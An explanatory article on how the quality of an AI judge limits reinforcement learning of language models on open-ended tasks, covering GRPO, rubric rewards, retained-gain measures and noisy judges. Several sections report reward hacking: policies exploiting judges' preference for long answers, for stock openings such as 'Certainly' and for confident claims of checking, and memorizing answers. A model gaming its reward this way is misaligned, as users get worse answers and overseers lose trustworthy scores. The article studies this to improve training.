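# How judge quality limits reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, and how much a weaker judge retains

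## How a judge's score trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. The policy gets almost no other guidance in this phase about what a good response looks like, so errors in the scorer become errors in what the policy learns. The practical questions are therefore how good the scorer has to be and how much of the improvement remains with a cheaper or weaker one.

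### Tasks with and without an answer key

For some tasks the scorer is a short program that checks whether a maths answer matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits training on such checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule leaves the policy little to exploit.

Essays, career advice and research reports have no answer key. Two good responses may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad one may get every fact right but miss what the user wanted. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended. For these tasks, another model, called the judge, has to score the responses. Judges come in three main forms.

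The oldest kind of judge is the reward model. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers then train a language model to give each response a single number that fits those choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that response A beats response B to be σ(r_A − r_B), where r is each response's number and σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability. Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with a reward model of this kind (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reward models need a large volume of comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

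A prompted judge doesn't need preference data. Developers instruct an existing language model to rate a response, say from 1 to 10, and rescale the rating to lie between 0 and 1. They can also show the judge a reference answer to compare against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use judges that score from 0 to 9. They average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, so a judge that splits its probability equally between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. Developers can also have the judge compare responses two at a time and use each response's share of wins as its reward. For a group of eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons instead of eight separate ratings.

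The third form uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual way of turning the marks into a reward:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The criteria below are invented for illustration, but the weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues give their four categories of criteria.

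| Criterion | Category | Weight | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Explains why the two drugs interact | Optional | 0.3 | Met |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop the warfarin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met |

The response earns 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2 out of a possible 2.9, for a reward of 0.76. If the judge had wrongly credited the missing suggestion, the reward would have been 1.0. Some rubrics word a pitfall as the mistake itself and give it a negative weight, so a response that makes the mistake loses points while the denominator stays the same.

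A checker fits the same formula. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, it is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, which a program can mark. Its reward can express only two grades of quality. Four yes-or-no criteria can express more, though fewer than their 16 possible combinations of marks, because some combinations earn the same reward. With the weights above, for example, a response that meets only the essential criterion gets the same reward as one that meets only the important and the optional ones. Rubrics can also add something where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check on the final answer would miss.

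### One training step

Most of the experiments on judges use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

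Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so a polite opening gets as much credit as the crucial sentence. The full algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

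Zhang and colleagues give an example of a group of eight rewards in which six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The mean is 5.4 ÷ 8 = 0.675. The squared distances from the mean average 0.069, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.263.

| Responses | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.8 | +0.125 | +0.47 |
| One | 0.6 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
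| One | 0 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

The response that scored 0.6 loses probability, even though it met a good part of its rubric, because the rest of the group did better. The six top responses are reinforced equally. They are probably not equally good, but the judge gave them the same score, so the policy can't learn which to prefer. Of the 28 possible pairs in this group, 15 are tied.

If a more generous judge adds 0.1 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. Only score differences within the group affect how the policy is trained, so a judge can be far too lenient or far too harsh on every response without doing harm, as long as the error is the same for each. But if a judge adds 0.1 only to the longer responses, those differences change and the policy learns to write longer responses.

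If all eight responses score 0.8, or all eight score 0, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. Their proof uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that division, identical rewards make the formula zero over zero, and Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, set the advantage to zero in that case.

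Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. A group with nearly identical scores can therefore still change the policy a lot, although *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) argues roughly that such a group teaches almost nothing. If seven responses score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the one at 0.81 gets an advantage of +2.65, a stronger push than any in the table above. If the difference of 0.01 was noise in the judge, the policy has taken a large step in an arbitrary direction. Bhattarai and colleagues warn about this situation, in which noisy scores turn into noisy advantages. Motwani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the same response would get an advantage of less than 0.01.

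A judge's scores have to separate the responses that the current policy writes to a given prompt and put them in the right order. Ties are common. Zhang and colleagues counted them over the first 80 training steps on medical and scientific questions, using judges that marked one criterion at a time as true or false. Depending on the policy, the judge and the subject, 26% to 38% of response pairs had identical rewards. In 3% to 8% of groups, every response had the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts. Marking the whole rubric in a single call takes less compute, but it can produce many more of these uniform groups. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and one of the policies, their share on science questions rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

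A policy can raise its reward by learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking, so a rising reward doesn't prove that the responses are getting better. In careful experiments, the training judge therefore supplies the rewards, and a separate evaluator, usually a stronger model, grades the finished policy. Zhang and colleagues train with judges of 3 billion and 20 billion parameters and use gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, only for the final grading.

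### What "weaker" can mean

A judge can be weaker than another in several ways, and they don't always go together.

The simplest difference between judges is size. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Judges also differ in whether they write out their reasoning. Older reward models output a number without explanation, and *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift toward judges that write a critique or a chain of thought first. Liu and colleagues isolate this difference by training some models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to predict the score directly and others to reason before they score.

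A "weaker" judge is often one that agrees less with a reference. Liu and colleagues measure how closely each judge's scores track those of gpt-oss-120b, while Xie and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. This is convenient, but the reference is another model, which can be wrong too. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on about 91% of the criteria by weight, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

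A judge's strength also depends on the information it has. The judge in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment reads a source passage that the policy never sees. Without that passage, the same model would be a weaker judge. Finally, a judge can be weaker than the policy it grades, so a judge that is strong for one policy may be weak for another. Wolfe notes that judges struggle to grade responses to prompts they cannot solve themselves.

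Xie and colleagues' measurements show that a judge can be weaker in one of these senses and stronger in another. On rubrics for science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.609 on a standard measure of agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 the same way, but its score rose to 0.835 when the researchers trained a small classifier to read the verdict from its internal activity. With the classifier, the smaller model agreed with GPT-4o more than the larger one did, so calling either of them "the weaker judge" without saying in what respect would be misleading.

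### Why developers use weaker judges

One reason is the compute that judging takes. Bhattarai and colleagues sample 32 responses to each of 64 prompts at every training step, which requires 2,048 judge calls, and they report that these calls take up most of the running time. Scoring each criterion separately would take about 10,000 to 20,000 calls, because their rubrics have 5 to 10 criteria. To save compute, they use gpt-oss-120b to write the rubrics once and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to judge responses at every step. *RubricEM* (2026) also uses most of its calls for judging. For a batch of 32 questions, it makes 256 calls to score responses and 32 to write rubrics.

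Judges that reason need even more compute. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each for the policy and another four for the judge, in runs of about 120 hours. Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts, took 10.7 times as long to judge as the small model with the classifier.

The overhead isn't always so large. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a gpt-oss-120b judge added about 33% to the time, which it describes as manageable. But the run with the judge also used five GPUs instead of four, so it took about 66% more GPU-hours.

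The other reason is that a stronger judge may not be available. Motwani and colleagues observe that rubric methods often rely on a judge that is larger and stronger than the policy. Such a judge exists for a small open model, but a lab training its best model yet has nothing stronger of its own to grade it with. Even a judge that is good enough at the start may become inadequate as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath* noted this problem with reward models and addressed it by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's newer responses. Motwani and colleagues avoid the need for a stronger model by using a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge.

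## What "retained gain" and "ceiling" mean and how they are measured

Take a policy that scores 40 out of 100 before training, 60 after training with a strong judge and 56 after training with a weak one. (The numbers are invented.) Dividing 56 by 60 gives 93%, but that credits the weak judge with 40 points the policy already had. The retained share compares only the gains:

retained share = (weak-judge score − start) ÷ (strong-judge score − start)

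Here the share is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. A share above 100% means training with the weak judge produced the better policy. A negative share means the policy got worse with the weak judge but improved with the strong one. The share also depends on how good the strong judge is. If a third judge could raise the same policy's score to 80, the weak judge would retain only 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, of that larger gain.

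### Why small gains make the ratio unreliable

Suppose instead that the strong judge raises the score by only 4 points, to 44, and the weak judge raises it to 43.2. The retained share is still 80%. But if the strong-judge run had happened to come out 2 points lower, the share would be 160%, and if it had come out 2 points higher, 53%. Luck in the weak-judge run adds to the uncertainty. When both trained scores have an independent error of size σ, a standard approximation is:

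uncertainty in the share ≈ σ × √(1 + share²) ÷ strong-judge gain

If each judge's gain has an error of 2 points, a retained gain of 80% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points when the strong judge's gain is 20 points, and by about 64 when it is 4. Averaging over training runs reduces this uncertainty slowly, and getting from 64 percentage points to 10 would take about 41 runs with each judge.

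Errors of 2 points are common. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, reports results over three training seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar leaves out differences between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, concludes that a 2-point gain from a single seed is not defensible.

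Small test sets make this worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models on mathematics with 20 different seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

The same problem affects comparisons of judges on open-ended tasks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, a policy scored 40.0 on research questions after training with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 40.2 with the 20-billion-parameter one. The standard deviations over repeated runs were 7.1 and 2.8, so we can't tell from these scores which judge was better. Other differences are clearer. When the judges gave true-or-false verdicts on science questions, the same policy scored 30.2 with the smaller judge and 33.4 with the larger one, and the standard deviations were 0.3 and 0.6.

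### Performance gap recovered

Research on weak supervision often uses a different ratio, performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their experiments, a small model labels examples and a larger model, the student, learns to predict those labels without reinforcement learning.

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

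The strong ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the strong ceiling.

PGR differs from the retained share mainly in its lower reference, which is the supervisor's own score on the task rather than the policy's score before training. The invented cases below use the strong-judge policy as the upper reference for both measures, so that only the lower reference differs.

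| Policy at start | Weak judge's own score | After weak judge | After strong judge | Retained share | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 80% | 60% |
| 40 | 30 | 56 | 60 | 80% | 87% |
| 55 | 40 | 50 | 60 | −100% | 50% |

In the last row, training has made the policy worse, but PGR is still 50% because the policy remains better than its judge. Something similar happened in Burns and colleagues' chess puzzle experiments, where some large students with very weak supervisors scored lower than the same model did with no training on the puzzles.

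PGR is the right measure of whether a model can outperform its supervisor, but a developer choosing between two judges needs the retained share. PGR figures from different papers also may not be comparable, because the lower reference varies. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the peak accuracy on mathematics of a policy trained by the weak judge alone. On open-ended tasks, the original definition also requires the judge to write responses itself, so that the evaluator can give the judge a score.

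### Peak, final score and limit

People use "ceiling" to mean the best score a policy reaches during training, its score at the end of training, or the level it would approach with unlimited training. Which of two judges ranks higher can depend on the definition used.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that picked the better of two. A separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Two of the judges started as the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the researchers trained only one of them to match the evaluator's preferences. The trained judge's policy reached the higher peak, 803, but by step 460 it had dropped to 501, while the untrained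 judge's policy stood at 542. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point drop means that the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. The final 41-point difference means that the untrained judge's policy would win only about 56% of comparisons with the other policy, and the ratings don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

A measured peak also tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be one that error pushed up. Raychev and colleagues usually rated a run 47 times during training. If a policy's quality never changed and each rating had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the 47 would be about 2.2 points too high on average. They therefore also report the average of the five highest ratings, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

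Reward hacking can keep the training judge's score rising past the peak, so finding the peak requires a separate evaluator. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. They call this "cheating" because a real weak supervisor wouldn't have the correct labels. Stopping according to the weak labels gained only about 5 points. A developer who has only the training judge may therefore be unable to reach the peak a paper reports.

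A developer with a better but expensive evaluator can use it for occasional checks and keep the version of the policy that scores highest. Because that evaluator helped choose the policy, the final score should come from fresh prompts and preferably from another evaluator.

The limit after unlimited training has to be extrapolated. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve:

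score = start + (A − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, A is the limit, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper illustrates how a run that improves quickly can end below one that improves slowly. For judges, this means the retained share depends on when training stops. In the invented example below, both policies start at 40 and B is 1. The policy trained with the weak judge has a limit of 60 and a C_mid of 100, and the one trained with the strong judge has a limit of 70 and a C_mid of 400.

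| Compute | Weak-judge policy | Strong-judge policy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 167% |
| 1,600 | 58.8 | 64.0 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 60.0 | 70.0 | 67% |

Estimating A from real runs is difficult. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only after very long training and that shorter runs can't identify the limit reliably. It had enough data to fit the full curve only for its 20-million-parameter models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted one curve with a limit and one without to the same runs, and both fitted well. All three papers study reasoning, not open-ended writing. This S-shaped curve also can't represent a fall in true quality, which can happen with a flawed judge.

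The ceiling that matters for whether a judge limits its policy is the highest true quality the policy reaches with that judge, however long it trains. Apart from measurement error, an observed peak is a lower bound on this ceiling.

### How the evaluator changes the answer

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) trained three models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday and specialist tasks. A model's score is the percentage of its instructions without a critical failure, such as a missing step that would prevent the user from reaching the goal.

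The training reward came from How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To build it, the researchers collected about 73,000 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5, keeping only cases where GPT-5 gave the same verdict twice, and trained the small model to reproduce them. On 200 examples that people had also labelled, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% and with the human majority on 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83%. The policies also earned reward for correct formatting and for staying close to the length of a reference answer.

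Afterwards, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same responses as How2Judge.

| Policy | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 → 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 → 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 → 24.8 (+9.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 → 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 → 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 → 28.1 (+8.0) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.3 → 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 → 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 → 20.3 (+6.8) |

All three evaluators found gains, so the policies didn't merely learn to score well with How2Judge. But the evaluators disagree about how large the gains are and which policy improved most. Olmo-3-7B-Think has the largest gain according to GPT-5 and the smallest according to Gemini. The evaluators graded identical responses, so luck in training can't explain the disagreement, and with 7,000 test items the sampling error is under a point per score. GPT-5 isn't an independent check either, because How2Judge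 was trained on its verdicts and may have the same blind spots. Gemini is the only evaluator here from a different lineage, and the gains it measured are 64% to 80% as large as those How2Judge measured.

For Qwen3-4B, Gemini's gain of 9.2 points is smaller than How2Judge's 13.2, but it is a larger percentage improvement (59% against 44%) because the starting score is lower. The retained share also depends on the scale. If training with a weak judge gains 200 Elo points and training with a strong one gains 400, the share is 50%. The same results expressed as win rates against the starting policy are 76% and 91%. The starting policy would win 50% against itself, so the gains are 26 and 41 percentage points, and the share is 63%.

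An evaluator that shares the training judge's bias can score exploitation of that bias as progress. In preliminary runs without the length reward, Chang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B policy scored 67.0 instead of 48.6, with answers 53% longer than the references. They attribute such gains to the policy exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Even a separate, stronger evaluator can overrate a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

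Re-scoring policies with a different model is a weaker check if that model comes from the same family as the training judge. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trained policies for long-form writing with one Qwen judge and re-scored them with another that was not used in training. Its method still beat every alternative, which rules out simple overfitting to one model, but the policies may have overfit to preferences that Qwen models share. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models as the evaluator, judges and policies, and trained the judges on the evaluator's labels. When they checked their main comparison of judge types with a different, larger Qwen3 model, the type that had usually won before won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the result.

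### What a fair comparison requires

Both policies must start from the same model and train on the same data for the same number of steps. Equal steps aren't always enough, because policies can peak at different times. When trained with one of Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. At a given step, one policy could be near its best and another well past it, so researchers should report the whole curve or choose the stopping rule in advance.

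The judges also need the same prompts and output format. When Zhang and colleagues had their 3-billion-parameter judge give its verdict before its critique instead of after, one policy's score on science questions rose from 30.2 to 34.6. Switching to the 20-billion-parameter judge while keeping the original format raised the score only to 33.4. If the two judges had used different formats, readers could have mistaken the effect of format for an effect of size.

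Each judge should be used to train several policies with different seeds. Grading one policy several times, as *Tournament-GRPO* does in its check with the second judge, measures only the noise in the grading. When the strong judge's gain is small, the two gains and their errors are more informative than the ratio.

Finally, the evaluator should come from a different model family than either judge and should not have supplied the labels that trained them. Zhang and colleagues' evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, is from the same family as their 20-billion-parameter judge but not their smaller one. Any preferences the two gpt-oss models share would favour the policy trained with the larger judge and make the retained share look lower than it is.

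## The argument that a policy cannot outgrow its judge

A familiar argument holds that a policy can't become much better than the model that grades it. It runs as follows:

1. Training moves the policy toward responses that the judge scores highly.
2. A judge cannot tell better from worse among responses above its own level.
3. So the policy stops improving near the judge's level.

If the argument is sound, a weaker judge lowers the best performance a policy can reach, and longer training can't compensate. Both premises are partly true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

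### Limits that come from the policy

GRPO makes a response more likely when it scores above its group's average, so training pushes the policy toward responses the judge scores highly. How far the policy moves in that direction also depends on the policy itself.

The algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy already sometimes produces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO mathematically and shows that a policy with no chance of giving a good response to a prompt never learns to give one, even with a perfect judge. The paper's model treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what the policy learns from other prompts.

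A policy can also earn a high reward without learning much. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on eight mathematics problems, scoring their answers against the correct ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and had by then gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them, which the researchers take as a sign that it had memorized the answers. A better scorer would not have helped, because the training already used the correct answers.

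### Recognizing good work and producing it

The second premise, that a model grades about as well as it writes, is often wrong because grading is easier. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. In the warfarin example above, the policy had to produce the warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, while the judge only had to find it in the response. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Where it is wide, a judge can correctly rank responses that it could not have written.

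The gap can narrow as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One verifier it cites, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The same verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge that rejected only 17% of wrong answers and 49% of correct ones on the same problems would accept 83% of the wrong answers and 51% of the correct ones. But almost all the error rates in the survey come from fixed sets of outputs, while a policy's outputs change during training.

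Recognizing quality is the hard part of some open-ended tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other.

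Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually match between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely beat chance and none of the other models clearly did.

These results are weaker evidence about true quality than they seem. The benchmark measures agreement with expert opinion, not which proposal would have led to better research, and the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and without any filtering for confidence. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about 10 minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort does seem to help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

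Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so they don't directly measure a single gap, but they make it plausible that a model can do good research with feedback from experiments before any model can reliably grade a research proposal on paper. On such tasks, verification may be harder than generation, which would reverse the generation–verification gap.

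### Why random errors slow training without stopping it

Even a judge that is often wrong can train a policy. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are good, t the rate at which the judge accepts good ones, and f the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Good responses contribute t × p to the average reward and bad ones contribute f × (1 − p), so:

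expected reward = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

If a judge rewards good responses with probability t = 0.9 and bad ones with probability f = 0.4, a policy that gives good responses half the time earns an average reward of 0.65. If the policy improves to 60%, it earns 0.70. A perfect judge's reward would have risen twice as much, from 0.50 to 0.60. The noisy judge gets many individual responses wrong, but over thousands of them it still reinforces good ones more often than bad ones.

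In Rad and colleagues' model, whether the policy improves depends on t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. The policy improves if t − f is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. A similar calculation works for a judge that compares two responses. If the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, the better response leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of the lead a perfect judge would give it. So if Fable 5's mistakes on TASTE were random, it could in principle still train a policy to write proposals that experts prefer.

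Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the noise does more harm as the policy gets better. The average difference in advantage between a good and a bad response becomes (t − f) ÷ σ. The difference under the judge above compares with the difference under a perfect judge as follows:

| Share of good responses | Perfect judge | Noisy judge | Noisy ÷ perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
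| 50% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 52% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.40 | 42% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.63 | 16% |

When nearly every response is good, a perfect judge rejects only the few bad ones. The noisy judge also rejects a tenth of the good ones, and these wrongly rejected responses far outnumber the bad ones.

Rad and colleagues calculate that, late in training, the share of bad responses shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ steps² with a perfect judge, but only in proportion to 1 ÷ steps with a judge that sometimes rejects good responses. To cut the remaining bad responses to a tenth, a developer would then have to extend the run to about 3.2 times its current length with the perfect judge and 10 times with the noisy one. Both policies approach the same limit, which is why the paper describes noise as changing the rate of learning and not its "fate". But a developer with a fixed training budget ends up with a worse policy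 if the judge is noisy.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

The most direct tests of this argument use mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, where researchers know the right answer and can corrupt the reward by a chosen amount, so the results are not evidence about essays or advice.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and flipped some of the test verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of error also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi, at t − f = 0.3 the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise.

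*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also corrupted the results of unit tests and found smaller losses. The average reward peaked at 0.892 with 5% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and at 0.851 with 40% of each, even though t − f fell from 0.9 to 0.2. Nearly all these figures are peaks of single runs, and one of the noisier settings reached 0.906, so differences of about 0.01 are probably due to chance.

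Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of a set of mathematics questions, which cuts the signal to a fifth of its strength. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. It therefore kept 95% of the gain (67.20 of 71.03 points). But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case, so it leaves out something about the policy.

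Rahman and colleagues tested this dependence on the policy more broadly. They replaced the correct answers to a chosen fraction of their training problems with the wrong answers that the model gave most often. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers corrupted as with clean ones. Qwen models held up on mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models got worse on those subjects from 50% upward, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

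This corruption is harsher than random flips because, on a corrupted problem, the correct answer always earns 0 and a popular wrong answer always earns 1. The Qwen models may have withstood it because the wrong answers had little in common across problems, while correct reasoning worked on all the clean ones. A policy can earn reward on the corrupted problems only by memorizing an answer to each. Llama apparently did so, since its training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast regardless of the level of corruption.

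Rahman and colleagues partly fixed this by training the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked reasoning, before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting model improved even with 70% of the answers corrupted, while the instruction-tuned Llama did not. How much judge error a developer can tolerate therefore depends on the model being trained.

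Earlier work cited by Rahman and colleagues is a reason to discount some of these results. In that work, random or wrong rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones. If a model improves under rewards that carry no information, its improvement under noisy rewards doesn't prove that it learned from the signal that remained.

### Errors a policy can learn to exploit

The calculation with t and f assumes that the judge accepts all bad responses at the same rate. Suppose it accepts most of them 40% of the time but accepts one kind, such as those that open with a confident claim to have double-checked everything, 95% of the time. A policy that works honestly and is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that always uses the trick gets 0.95. Honest improvement can't match that, because even a policy whose every response was good would get only 0.90.

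Measuring the judge before training may not reveal the problem. If 1% of the policy's bad responses use the trick, f rises only from 0.400 to 0.406. As the policy learns to use the trick in more of its bad responses, f climbs toward 0.95 and t − f falls from about 0.5 to −0.05, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Egashira and colleagues planted tricks like this in a checker for arithmetic tasks. With a correct checker, as Gupta and Joshi report, the policy got 85.6% right on its first attempt. When the checker also rewarded wrong responses that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it rewarded wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn a trick that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trick added and how often the policy produced it at the start. A trick that turns up in one response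 in 10,000 appears about once in 1,250 groups of eight, so a policy may train for a long time before finding it.

Real judges have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings, with no actual answer, 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Policies find weaknesses like these in training. The benefit of adding more judges is limited because models tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

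The models in TASTE made errors of both kinds. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points. A policy can't control the order, and averaging over both orders cancels a general preference for one position. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. A policy can learn to exploit this preference, probably by writing proposals that fit the prompt closely whether or not the research is any good.

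So the argument is right that a judge can impose a ceiling, but wrong about where it lies. A policy stops improving when exploiting some flaw in the judge raises its reward more than giving better answers would, and this point need not be near the judge's own level. A judge that writes very well but overrates long answers may cap its policy early. A policy may also learn to write better than a mediocre judge if the judge's mistakes follow no pattern that the policy can learn.

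### Errors among the best responses

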